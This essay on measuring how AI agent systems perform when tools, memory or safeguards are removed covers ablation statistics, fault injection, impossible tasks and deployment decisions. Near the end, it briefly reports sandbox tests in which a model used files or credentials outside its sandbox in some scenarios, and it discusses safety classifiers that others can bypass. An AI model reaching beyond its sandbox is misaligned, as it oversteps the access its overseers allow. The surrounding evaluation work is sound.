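Each reduced system should attempt the same tasks as the full one, so that the team can compare them task by task. Let b be the number of tasks that only the full system solves, and c the number that only the reduced system solves. With n tasks,

drop = (b − c) / n

Tasks with the same outcome in both conditions provide no evidence of a difference. McNemar's exact test, which Liu and Han used, calculates how often tossing a fair coin b + c times would give a split at least as uneven as b to c.

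Suppose the system loses 6 of 45 tasks without web search and gains none. The drop is 13 percentage points, and a split this uneven would occur by chance about 3% of the time (p = 0.03). If the system loses 9 tasks and gains 3, the drop is still 13 points, but p is 0.15. With fewer than six changed outcomes, no result can be significant at the usual 5% level.

Small benchmarks miss moderate drops in performance. Liu and Han calculated that a 45-task test has a 50% chance of detecting a gap of about 13 points, while a 445-task test has an 80% chance of detecting a gap of about 5 points. They assumed that two conditions give different outcomes on 14% of tasks, or about 6 tasks out of 45. At that rate, a 45-task test has less than an 80% chance of detecting even the largest possible gap.

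A collapse is easier to detect than a smaller drop because it changes many more task outcomes. If, without web search, the system fails 20 of 45 tasks that it passed before and passes one that it failed before, p is about 0.00002. The team could therefore use 45 tasks to look for collapses and several hundred to measure smaller drops.

An interval is more useful than a p-value to someone who has to rely on the system. The standard error of the drop is approximately

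√(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n

Suppose the full system solves 80% of 445 tasks. With one support removed, it fails 40 tasks it had solved and solves 15 it had failed. The drop is 5.6 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 2.4 to 8.8. If the team treated the two scores as coming from separate sets of tasks, the interval would run from 0.1 to 11.1. A cautious operator would plan for a drop of about 9 points, near the upper end of the first interval.

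A test may find no significant drop only because it was too small. If, with less support, the system fails 3 of 45 tasks it used to pass and passes 3 it used to fail, the measured drop is zero, but the 95% interval still includes a drop of almost 11 points. To show that a drop is small, the team should decide in advance how large a drop it could accept, then check that the whole interval lies below that limit. Gringras did this with a limit of 2 points. One scaffold, in which a second copy of the model criticised each answer, lowered the share of safe answers by 0.6 points. The 95% interval ran from no change to a drop of 1.3 points, which was within the limit.

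When a condition has several runs, Liu and Han first average the results for each task and then calculate the interval over tasks. Otherwise, ten runs of 45 tasks would be treated as 450 separate tasks. Repeated runs make the result for those 45 tasks more precise but add no information about other kinds of work.

### Choosing which supports to remove together

Five supports that can each be on or off give 2⁵ = 32 configurations. Testing all of them, which is called a full factorial design, shows how each combination performs and how the supports interact.

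Whether a team can afford to test every combination of supports depends mostly on the cost per attempt. Liu and Han paid about $0.40 per attempt for Claude Opus 5.5 on hard coding tasks. At that price, running all 32 combinations of five supports once on 445 tasks would cost about $5,700. Ten supports have 1,024 combinations, which would cost about $182,000. Testing five supports is manageable if software can grade the answers, but not if a person has to read all 14,240 of them.

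A smaller test plan covers the full system, the five single removals and the ten pairs, which makes 16 configurations. These tests measure how far performance drops from the full system and show whether any two supports can replace each other. They miss drops that occur only when three supports fail. In the supplier system, web search, the document store and the notes might each be enough to find most facts. Suppose the system succeeds on 80% of tasks while at least one of them works, but on 30% if all three fail. Removing any one or two supports would then cause no drop. The team should therefore also remove any larger group of supports that do the same job.

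In a fractional factorial design, the team tests a chosen subset of the 32 configurations and estimates the results for the rest. The usual half contains the configurations with an even number of supports missing: the full system, the ten systems with two supports removed, and the five with only one support left. This half includes no system with just one support removed, so the team would have to estimate the performance drops from single removals by assuming that interactions among three or more supports are negligible.

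That assumption fails in the supplier system. Suppose the skill document and the checking model make no difference. In the half design, the average success rate is 80% when both are present and 80% when both are missing. When exactly one is missing, one of the four configurations also lacks all three sources of facts, so the average is (80 + 80 + 80 + 30) / 4 = 67.5%. The interaction formula then gives

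80 − 67.5 − 67.5 + 80 = +25

The analysis would show a 25-point interaction between two supports that have no effect. The 25 points would actually come from the three sources of facts, but the half design can't separate the two explanations. A fractional design is most useful for screening a long list of supports before testing the suspicious ones directly.

Even with a full factorial design, a team can misjudge the effect of removing a component if it looks only at averages. In this example, web search makes a difference only when the document store and the notes are both missing, which is true in a quarter of the configurations, so its average effect is 12.5 points. But removing it doesn't change the full system's score, and lowers the score by 50 points if the other two are already gone.

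### Degrading a support by steps

Partial loss of a support can harm performance more than complete loss. In experiments by Kaynar and colleagues, agents gave more false answers when a tool returned half its data than when it refused access. The team should therefore reduce each support in steps, for example by cutting the number of search results from ten to five, two and then none, or by shortening the context window in stages. Plotting the success rate at each step gives a response curve.

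*AgentCE-Bench* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026), for example, includes a task in which an agent fills gaps in a weekly course timetable. Each course must meet the limits for its own slot, and the whole timetable must stay within limits on totals such as price. The researchers can make the task longer by adding gaps, or harder by adding decoys, courses that fit their slot but break one of the overall limits.

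In one test, 0%, 10% or 30% of an agent's tool calls were randomly rejected, as might happen on an unreliable network. The agent used Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, which had scored 81.5% on the timetable tasks when its tools always worked. Rejecting 10% of calls noticeably lowered its results across the tasks, and rejecting 30% lowered them further. Results fell most on tasks with many gaps and decoys.

The extra work of retrying probably doesn't explain the whole loss. If 30% of calls are rejected and an agent repeats each one until it succeeds, it needs 1 / (1 − 0.3) ≈ 1.43 times as many calls. The model averaged 156 steps per task across the benchmark, so it would need about 223, well under the limit of 600. But the benchmark also limits how often an agent may search for courses or check the totals. If rejected calls count towards those limits, the agent loses information it can't get back. A team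 designing a similar test should decide in advance whether failed calls count towards the agent's limits.

The experiment used one model and 54 timetable tasks, with a single task for each combination of gaps and decoys. The results are good evidence that more failures do more harm, but they don't show exactly how the harm grows as failures increase. When Chen and colleagues tested Qwen3-4B on retail tasks, it succeeded about 64% of the time with no faults, 53% when 5% of calls had a fault, and 20% when 40% did. These results suggest a rough curve that falls fastest at the start, with a drop of about 11 points over the first 5% of faults. A team that tested only the 0% and 40% rates and drew a straight line between them would expect a drop of about 5 points at 5%.

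A test can also change formats in steps. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) defines three levels of change to a tool. The mild level renames fields, for example from "flight_number" to "flightNumber". The medium level also changes how the tool writes dates and times and wraps its reply in an extra layer. The severe level adds abbreviations, rearranges the data and mixes in irrelevant text.

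### Injecting faults

The team should inject some faults that produce an error message and others that don't, and score the two kinds separately. It should also count how many faults reach the model, because the scaffold may repair some of them first.

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models on GAIA and on 26 airline tasks from tau-bench, with a 20% chance of a fault on each call. Most models did almost as well with faults as without them. Their published pseudocode suggests a reason. After a fault, the test software itself tries the call again up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of success. The model receives a fault only if all three tries fail:

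0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.021

Only about 2% of calls end in a fault that the model has to handle. In a run of 20 calls, the model has about a 35% chance of meeting at least one. If all of the original faults reached the model, the chance would be about 99%.

Nine tenths of the faults were also visible failures such as timeouts and refused connections. The rest returned incomplete, unreadable or empty data, and none returned a believable wrong value. These results are good evidence about rare, visible faults in a scaffold that retries. They don't conflict with the large drops Chen and colleagues found, because the models in that study encountered faults much more often. Rabanser and colleagues caution that their faults cover only part of what agents encounter in use.

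The team should inject faults into the supplier system's important calls, such as the one that fetches a contract price, because most purely random faults would hit harmless calls. The chosen call should return a plausible wrong result in one run and an error in another. For each fault, the team should record whether the agent noticed it, recovered, reported it or gave a false answer.

### Tasks that have become impossible

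Some tasks should be impossible to complete without the removed support, so that the right response is to stop and explain what is missing. Many benchmarks give no credit for this response, so testers may have to write their own.

The team can make an ordinary task unanswerable by deleting the only record that contains the answer. For example, it could ask which bank account a supplier used in March after removing the March invoice. The supplier should be fictional, or the model might know the answer from its training data. The team should also check that the answer doesn't remain in the notes or in an email.

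Every impossible task needs a solvable version in which the invoice is still there. Otherwise, a system that always gives up would get a perfect score. The team should report how often the system stops correctly, how often it invents an answer, and how often it gives up on a solvable version. If an impossible task involves changing a database, the grader should require an explanation as well as an unchanged database, because an agent that crashes also leaves the database unchanged.

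If a system gives no false answers in n independent tests, the 95% upper confidence limit on its false-answer rate is about 3 / n. After 60 impossible tasks without a false answer, the true rate could still be 5%. Lowering the limit to 1% takes about 300 tasks without a false answer.

### Summary scores and what they hide

A team with dozens of results will want to combine them, and the choice of formula can hide a serious loss. Reynolds proposes a profile stability index, which measures whether a system keeps the same pattern of strengths and weaknesses. For each disturbance j, such as removing a tool, the evaluator calculates the correlation r_j between the system's scores in different areas before and after. The formula then averages the correlations over all disturbances on a transformed scale:

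z̄ = average of arctanh(r_j)

index = (1 + tanh(z̄)) / 2

An index of 1 means the pattern is unchanged, 0.5 means the old and new patterns are unrelated, and 0 means the pattern has reversed. Reynolds suggests treating 0.85 or more as robust.

Reynolds points out that the index ignores the level of performance. The table applies the index to three invented systems, each tested in three areas with one disturbance. For perfect correlations, arctanh is infinite, so the table shows the limiting value.

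| Scores with full support | Scores with reduced support | Index | Average drop (points) | Retention | Largest drop in one area (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80, 60, 40 | 40, 30, 20 | 1.00 | 30 | 0.50 | 40 |
| 80, 60, 40 | 80, 60, 0 | 0.98 | 13 | 0.78 | 40 |
| 80, 81, 79 | 80, 79, 81 | 0.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 2 |

The first system loses half its performance but has a perfect index, because all its scores fall by the same proportion. The second fails completely in one area and still has an index of 0.98. The third loses nothing on average, but its index is zero because small changes reversed the order of three nearly equal scores.

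Averaging over disturbances can hide more. If one disturbance leaves the pattern almost unchanged, with a correlation of 0.999, and another scrambles it, with a correlation of zero, the combined index is still 0.98 because the transformation gives great weight to correlations close to 1.

Reynolds recommends reporting a second number beside the index. For each disturbance, it divides the average score afterwards by the average score before, with a maximum of 1, and then averages the results. This is a form of retention, and it would be 0.50 for the first system. Rabanser and colleagues use a similar ratio to measure robustness to faults, with a the success rate without faults and a_f the rate with them:

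fault robustness = min(a_f / a, 1)

The same formula covers changes in tool format and rewordings of the request. Rewording reduced performance more than the other two changes, especially on GAIA. Because the ratio is capped, it can't show when removing a support improves performance. Like any retention figure, it also needs to be reported with the two success rates it compares.

A success rate can also hide how predictable the system is. One system might solve the same half of its tasks every time, while another solves each task half the time. Both score 50%, but an operator can learn which tasks to give the first. Rabanser and colleagues measure this by running each task several times and averaging

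(2p − 1)²

over all tasks, where p is the share of successful runs on a task. The first system gets 1 and the second gets 0 with enough runs. With only five runs per task, the second would average 0.2 by chance. A system that always fails also gets 1, so this measure too needs the success rate beside it.

The team should report the worst result as well as the average. Gringras's 7.3-point drop was an average over six models, whose results ranged from a gain of 0.9 points for Llama 4 to a loss of 15.6 for Claude Opus 4.6. But the worst of many results is usually partly due to bad luck. If all 16 configurations of the supplier system had the same true success rate, and reruns varied as much as Liu and Han assumed, the lowest score would on average be about 7 points below that rate with 45 tasks and about 2 points below it with 445. Rerunning the worst configuration and estimating its success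 rate from only the new runs removes this bias.

Repeated testing creates a problem if developers adjust the system to handle the particular faults in the test. Reynolds suggests choosing disturbances at random for each evaluation and publishing them only afterwards. Developers would know, for example, that the document store might fail, but not which files would be missing.

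## Deciding whether to deploy a system that depends on its scaffold

Tests with reduced support give a success rate for each condition. To choose between systems, an operator also has to estimate how often each condition will occur and how much harm a failure would do.

### Expected loss

These estimates combine into an expected loss per task:

expected loss = Σ pᵢ × fᵢ × cᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of tasks that meet support condition i, fᵢ is the system's failure rate in that condition, and cᵢ is the cost of a failure there.

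Suppose system A succeeds on 90% of tasks with its search tool and 30% without it, while system B succeeds on 86% and 80%. If the tool is missing for 2% of tasks, the average success rates are

A: 0.98 × 90 + 0.02 × 30 = 88.8%

B: 0.98 × 86 + 0.02 × 80 = 85.9%

A does better overall, although it loses two thirds of its successes without the tool. B would do better only if the tool were missing for more than about 7.4% of tasks.

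This comparison treats all failures as equally costly. Failures during an outage may be worse, for example because they all arrive on the same day. If an ordinary failure costs 1 and a failure without the tool costs 10, the expected losses are

A: 0.98 × 0.10 × 1 + 0.02 × 0.70 × 10 = 0.238

B: 0.98 × 0.14 × 1 + 0.02 × 0.20 × 10 = 0.177

and B is already better at 2%. In general, the two systems break even when

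p / (1 − p) = g / (k × h)

where p is the share of tasks without the tool, g is A's advantage with the tool (0.04), h is B's advantage without it (0.50), and k is how many times as much a failure costs without the tool. With k = 10, the break-even point falls to 0.8% of tasks. If the tool is missing for 2% of tasks, B is better whenever k is above about 4. An operator who can't put a price on a failure may still be able to judge whether it costs more than four times the usual amount.

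Real systems can switch rank in this way. On 114 retail tasks from τ²-bench, a successor to tau-bench, Chen and colleagues found that GLM-4.7 solved 60.5% with working tools and 29.8% with faulty ones, while Qwen3-235B solved 57.9% and 42.1%. At equal costs, Qwen would have the higher average if such faults affected more than about 17% of tasks. GLM led by only three tasks with working tools, which could be chance, but Qwen led by 14 with faulty ones. A third model, MiniMax-M2.5, beat both in each condition (64.9% and 56.1%), so an operator who could use it would not need this calculation.

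Operators should count invented answers separately from honest failures, because invented answers usually do more harm. Kaynar and colleagues ran a test that varied only the content of a faulty result. If an invented answer gets a harm score of 10 and an honest failure gets 1, the average harm per task in that test is about 3.7 for partial data and about 1.8 for a refusal. The two faults look more alike when operators compare only their failure rates, which were 58% and 39.5%.

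### How often support fails

An operator can compare the break-even points with a service's outage history. If tasks arrive evenly through the year, 7.4% of them corresponds to 27 days without the tool, and 0.8% to 69 hours. The 2025 AWS outage lasted 14 hours, or 0.16% of a year, so about five outages of that length in a year would reach the lower figure.

Unnoticed changes can last much longer. The bug that deleted reasoning in Claude Code was active for 15 days, or 4% of a year, although it affected only sessions that had sat idle. So an estimate based on a supplier's outage notices will probably be too low.

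The share of time an outage takes up can also differ from the share of tasks it affects. A five-hour outage is 3% of a week, but 12.5% of a 40-hour working week if it falls in office hours and people use the system only then.

A new service may have no history of failures. After 100 days without an outage, the 95% upper limit on the daily chance of one is still about 3%, assuming days are independent. Many operators will therefore have only a rough range for p. Because expected loss rises linearly with p, the average of that range is enough for a single choice between two systems. Suppose an operator thinks there is an 80% chance that the tool will be missing for 0.5% of tasks and a 20% chance that it will be missing for 8%. The average is 2%, so the earlier results still apply, but four fifths of that average comes from the less likely case. If switching later is easy, the operator could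 start with A and move to B if outages prove common.

Errors in the measured success rates also move the break-even point. Suppose the operator compares A and B on 445 tasks and their outcomes differ on 14% of them. The 95% interval for A's 4-point advantage then runs from about 0.5 to 7.5 points, which puts the break-even point for equal costs between about 1% and 13% of tasks. The operator can measure A's success rate without the tool less precisely. With only 45 tasks, the 30% estimate could be off by 13 points either way, but the break-even point would stay between about 6% and 10%.

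An operator can sometimes choose between systems without knowing how often tools will fail, because one system is better at every plausible fault rate. Chen and colleagues compared a small model with a version that had recovery training and a recovery memory. The second version's success rate was 9.0 to 22.2 percentage points higher at every fault rate tested, from 5% to 40% of tool calls, and the two versions succeeded almost equally often when the tools worked.

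### Failures that arrive together

An average can also hide how unevenly failures are spread over time. Suppose each system handles 1,000 tasks a day, and the search tool fails for whole days at a time, about seven days a year. These are the expected numbers of failed tasks:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day | 100 | 140 |
| Day without search | 700 | 200 |
| Average over all days | 112 | 141 |
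| Average over the worst tenth of days | 220 | 152 |

If the operator's staff can correct 250 mistakes a day, they can always keep up with B. With A, they leave 450 mistakes uncorrected on each day without search. Those mistakes reach customers, which is one way a mistake during an outage can cost ten times as much as an ordinary one.

The last row of the table is conditional value at risk, a measure from finance that gives the average result in the worst share of cases. Zhang and colleagues recommend reporting such tail measures for agents, along with the worst case.

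Supports can also fail together, which makes a backup less valuable than it looks. If two search services are each down 2% of the time for unrelated reasons, both are down at once 0.04% of the time. If a quarter of each service's downtime instead comes from a cloud provider that both use, both are down at once about 0.52% of the time, 13 times as often. The Bing outage of 2024 affected several search products at once, so a customer who had bought two of them might have lost both.

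### Responses to missing support

An operator can also keep A and plan what happens when search is missing. The table continues the example, with search missing for 2% of tasks and a cost of 10 for each failure without search. It assumes that the system always notices when search is missing.

| Plan | Expected loss per task |
|---|---|
| Use A and do nothing | 0.238 |
| Use B throughout | 0.177 |
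| Use A and switch to B when search is missing | 0.138 |
| Use A with a second search service, some causes of failure shared | 0.136 |
| Use A and hand tasks to people when search is missing | 0.128 |
| Use A and stop when search is missing | 0.118 |

Stopping counts as a loss of 1 per task here, because the user has to wait. Each task that people handle costs 1 in wages, and they fail on 5% of these tasks. The table leaves out the price of the second search service and of keeping B ready. The order could change with other figures, but all four plans for A do better than letting it continue without search.

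That advantage depends on A noticing that search is missing. In Kraishan's tests, agents noticed only 59% of silent faults. If A notices missing search at that rate, stopping when it does gives an expected loss of 0.167. Switching to B instead gives 0.179, which is slightly worse than using B all the time.

False alarms matter too, because search works for 98% of tasks. If a faulty check stops 5% of those tasks, the expected loss rises from 0.118 to 0.162. If the check sends them to B instead, the expected loss rises only from 0.138 to 0.140, because B does those tasks almost as well. An operator with an unreliable check should therefore probably switch to B instead of stopping.

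A fallback system must work without the support that has failed, and it needs its own tests. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes a related kind of fallback, though its purpose is to prevent misuse. When Fable 5 receives a request on certain sensitive topics, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. At launch, this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, and some of the requests that triggered it were harmless.

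The performance that customers lose can sometimes be measured. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) reports from Anthropic's figures that Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1, the same model with fewer safeguards, on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. How often the switch happens can also change between releases. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing. A customer who estimated p from the older model would need a new estimate.

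Handing work to people requires enough staff to do it. A team that can process 100 cases a day can handle only a tenth of A's daily work, so the operator has to decide in advance which cases come first. The staff also need another source for the information the search tool supplied.

Duplicating a support helps most when the copies have little in common. Chen and colleagues gave an agent five extra tools that reached the same shop data in other ways, such as searching for a product by name. With faulty tools, Qwen3-4B succeeded on 31.9% of tasks with the extra tools and 20.1% without them. The two tests may not have blocked the same tools, so the extra tools may not explain the whole gain. The extra tools would have been useless if the shop's database had failed.

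### Pinning versions and testing again

Pinning means staying on one fixed version of a scaffold or model instead of accepting updates automatically. It prevents unplanned changes but not outages or retirements, and many hosted services don't allow it. Pinning for a few months probably sacrifices little performance. Ben Sghaier and colleagues found no significant improvement across 35 releases of a coding scaffold with the model held fixed. The bigger drawback is that a pinned version misses security fixes, so the operator has to update eventually.

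Any change that could alter the success rate, with full or reduced support, is a reason to test again. The clearest cases are a new or retrained model, new instructions, a different tool or tool format, a new provider, and new limits on reasoning or reply length. Putting the system to a new use is a reason to redo the calculation, because a failure may do more harm even if the success rate stays the same.

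Services that can change without notice need scheduled tests. Running 45 tasks once a day would reveal a collapse in performance and would cost about $18 a day at Liu and Han's price of about $0.40 per attempt. Detecting smaller drops requires the larger tests described earlier, which an operator might run monthly and after each known change.

After the Claude Code incident, Anthropic also promised soak periods and gradual rollouts for changes that might make the product less capable. A soak period is a stretch of limited use before general release, which gives slow or rare faults time to appear. A gradual rollout starts with a small share of users.

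Suppose a system handles 10,000 tasks a day and 5% of its users receive a new version that lowers the success rate from 80% to 77%. Detecting the difference reliably takes roughly 1,500 tasks on the new version, or three days of use. In that time the change causes about 45 extra failures, compared with 900 if everyone had received it at once. A gradual rollout works only if the operator can tell which tasks succeeded. The soak period also has to include the conditions that trigger the fault, such as idle sessions in the case of the Claude Code bug.

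### When dependence is acceptable

Depending on a support is reasonable when its absence is easy to notice, stopping the system does little harm, and people can undo mistakes. A coding agent that proposes changes for automated tests and human review is a good candidate. If its search tool fails, the main harm is usually delay. An agent that sends payments is a much worse candidate, because a wrong payment may be hard to recover and may look normal until someone checks the accounts.

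A large enough benefit can also justify dependence. If B succeeded on only 70% of tasks with search and 60% without it, A would have the higher average success rate as long as search was missing for fewer than 40% of tasks. Operators should make the same comparison between a system they are considering and whatever they use now, even if that is people working without AI.

For some tasks, every system needs the same support. No model can report this morning's exchange rate without a source for it, so a low success rate without search is no reason to prefer another system. The operator should choose the system that most reliably stops and explains what is missing when the support is unavailable.

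Choosing A can itself raise the cost of an outage. If a company closes the department that used to do the work, it can no longer hand tasks to people, and the estimates that justified A no longer hold. An operator who wants to keep that option has to include the cost of maintaining it in the cost of A.

### Highest capability and dependable performance

Some evaluators look for the best scaffold on purpose. To find out whether a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack, they need to know what it can do with good tools, plenty of computing time and well-written instructions. Using the earlier notation, they are looking for

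highest capability = max over c of S(m, c, j)

while someone who relies on the system needs

average performance = Σ p_c × S(m, c, j)

together with the lowest score in any condition that might plausibly occur. Here p_c is the share of tasks performed with scaffold c.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires developers of the most advanced models to make this search for the highest capability. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), which compares the practices of eight developers, explains that evaluators have to match both the abilities of likely misusers and the model's expected use. They can do this by adapting the scaffold, tools and computing time.

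Some evaluations report pass@5, which counts a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently half the time, pass@5 is about 97%, but the chance that all five succeed is about 3%. Pass@5 matters if one success could do serious harm, but the chance that all five succeed is closer to what a business needs if it does the same job five times a week.

A weak scaffold makes a dangerous model look safer than it is, while a strong one makes a fragile system look more dependable than it is. At low reasoning effort, GPT-6 Astra scored 98.0% on ARC-AGI-3 with its reasoning and history preserved and 17.5% without them. The higher score is the right one for assessing the model's highest capability, but anyone who might lose that support in deployment should plan for the lower one.

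Testing can't rule out a better scaffold or a worse condition than those already tried. The best measured result is therefore a lower limit on what the model can do, and the worst is an upper limit on how well the system will do in its worst condition.

Dependence on support can be useful when a capability is dangerous. If a model can do something harmful only with a particular tool, withholding the tool reduces the risk, as long as people who would misuse the model can't supply the tool themselves.

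### Safe behaviour that depends on safeguards

Safety can also depend on removable support. Developers train models to decline harmful requests, and many also add classifiers, which are separate programs that check requests or replies and block some of them. Classifiers are part of the scaffold, so the system may be less safe without them, and tests run with them in place can't show by how much.

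Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two products that use the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology and is available to everyone, while organisations have to apply for Mythos. If a test found that Fable rarely gives dangerous help in these fields, the result would apply to the model with those safeguards in place and would provide little evidence about Mythos.

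Results for Mythos don't automatically apply to Fable. Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 known software flaws in a test that Help Net Security describes, but a Fable user who asked for similar work might get an answer from Opus 4.8 instead.

Findings about behaviour that the safeguards don't affect are more likely to carry over. Anthropic tested Mythos 5.2 in more than 1,800 scenarios inside a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain the model. In 3.1% of the scenarios, the model used files or credentials from outside the sandbox. Fable would probably behave similarly where its classifiers don't intervene, but only a test of Fable could confirm this.

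Expected loss applies to safety as well. Suppose a system gives a harmful reply to 0.1% of dangerous requests with its classifier and 20% without it, and the classifier is missing for 0.5% of requests. The average rate is

0.995 × 0.1% + 0.005 × 20% ≈ 0.2%

so half of the harmful replies come from the 0.5% of requests that no classifier checked. The usual remedy is to make the system fail closed, which means that it answers nothing until the classifier is working again. This prevents harm at the price of an outage. It also has to cover a classifier that responds but approves everything, because a check for missing responses would not detect that fault.

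Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that training produced, other people can run the model in their own scaffolds, without the developer's classifiers. Safe behaviour learned in training is part of the weights, but other people can change the weights too. The decision to publish should therefore depend on how the model behaves without external safeguards. The developer can't reverse publication, since copies remain in use after any withdrawal.

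### What official rules require

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act has the most direct legal requirement. High-risk AI systems must be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults in the system or its surroundings. Technical redundancy, including backup or fail-safe plans, is one way to achieve this. Providers must also state the system's accuracy, and how they measured it, in the instructions for use.

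The article doesn't mention accuracy with reduced support. The provider of system A could apparently declare 90% and leave out the 30%, although a drop of 60 points might be hard to reconcile with the duty to be resilient. Much will depend on technical standards, whose delay is one reason the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the requirements. Article 15 now applies from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as remote biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices.

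The rules apply to systems on the market before those dates only if their design later changes significantly. Replacing a whole scaffold could plausibly count as such a change. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) explains that developers can voluntarily follow the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code's safety chapter concerns only the most advanced models. Signatories include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026, and models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

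The safety chapter is mainly about severe risks such as cyberattacks and loss of control, but several of its requirements resemble tests with reduced support. Signatories have to compare the model's risk with safeguards in place to its risk at full capability. They must also estimate how likely the safeguards are to become less effective, and leave a safety margin in case the safeguards fail. Independent evaluators should have access to the model version with the fewest safeguards.

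Signatories must update their risk report when something undermines its reasoning. The chapter's examples include further training, access to new tools, more computing power while the model runs, a major change in how other systems use the model, and a serious incident. Signatories must normally update the reports for their most capable models at least every six months.

NIST, the US federal standards agency, offers voluntary guidance that is closer to operators' everyday problems. Its 2024 profile for generative AI suggests that organisations record where they rely too heavily on other companies' data, identify fallbacks, and regularly rehearse their response to a supplier's failure. They should also test the fallbacks, which may mean processing the work by hand. The playbook for NIST's general AI risk framework adds that organisations should consider redundancy for vital AI systems that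 outside suppliers provide.

The 2024 profile also advises customers to avoid contract terms that let a supplier end a critical service arbitrarily. It recommends asking for notice of serious incidents and for commitments on response times and the availability of critical support. These commitments can shorten an outage or give earlier warning of one. The customer still has to measure how its system performs during an outage, because the supplier doesn't know what else the system depends on.
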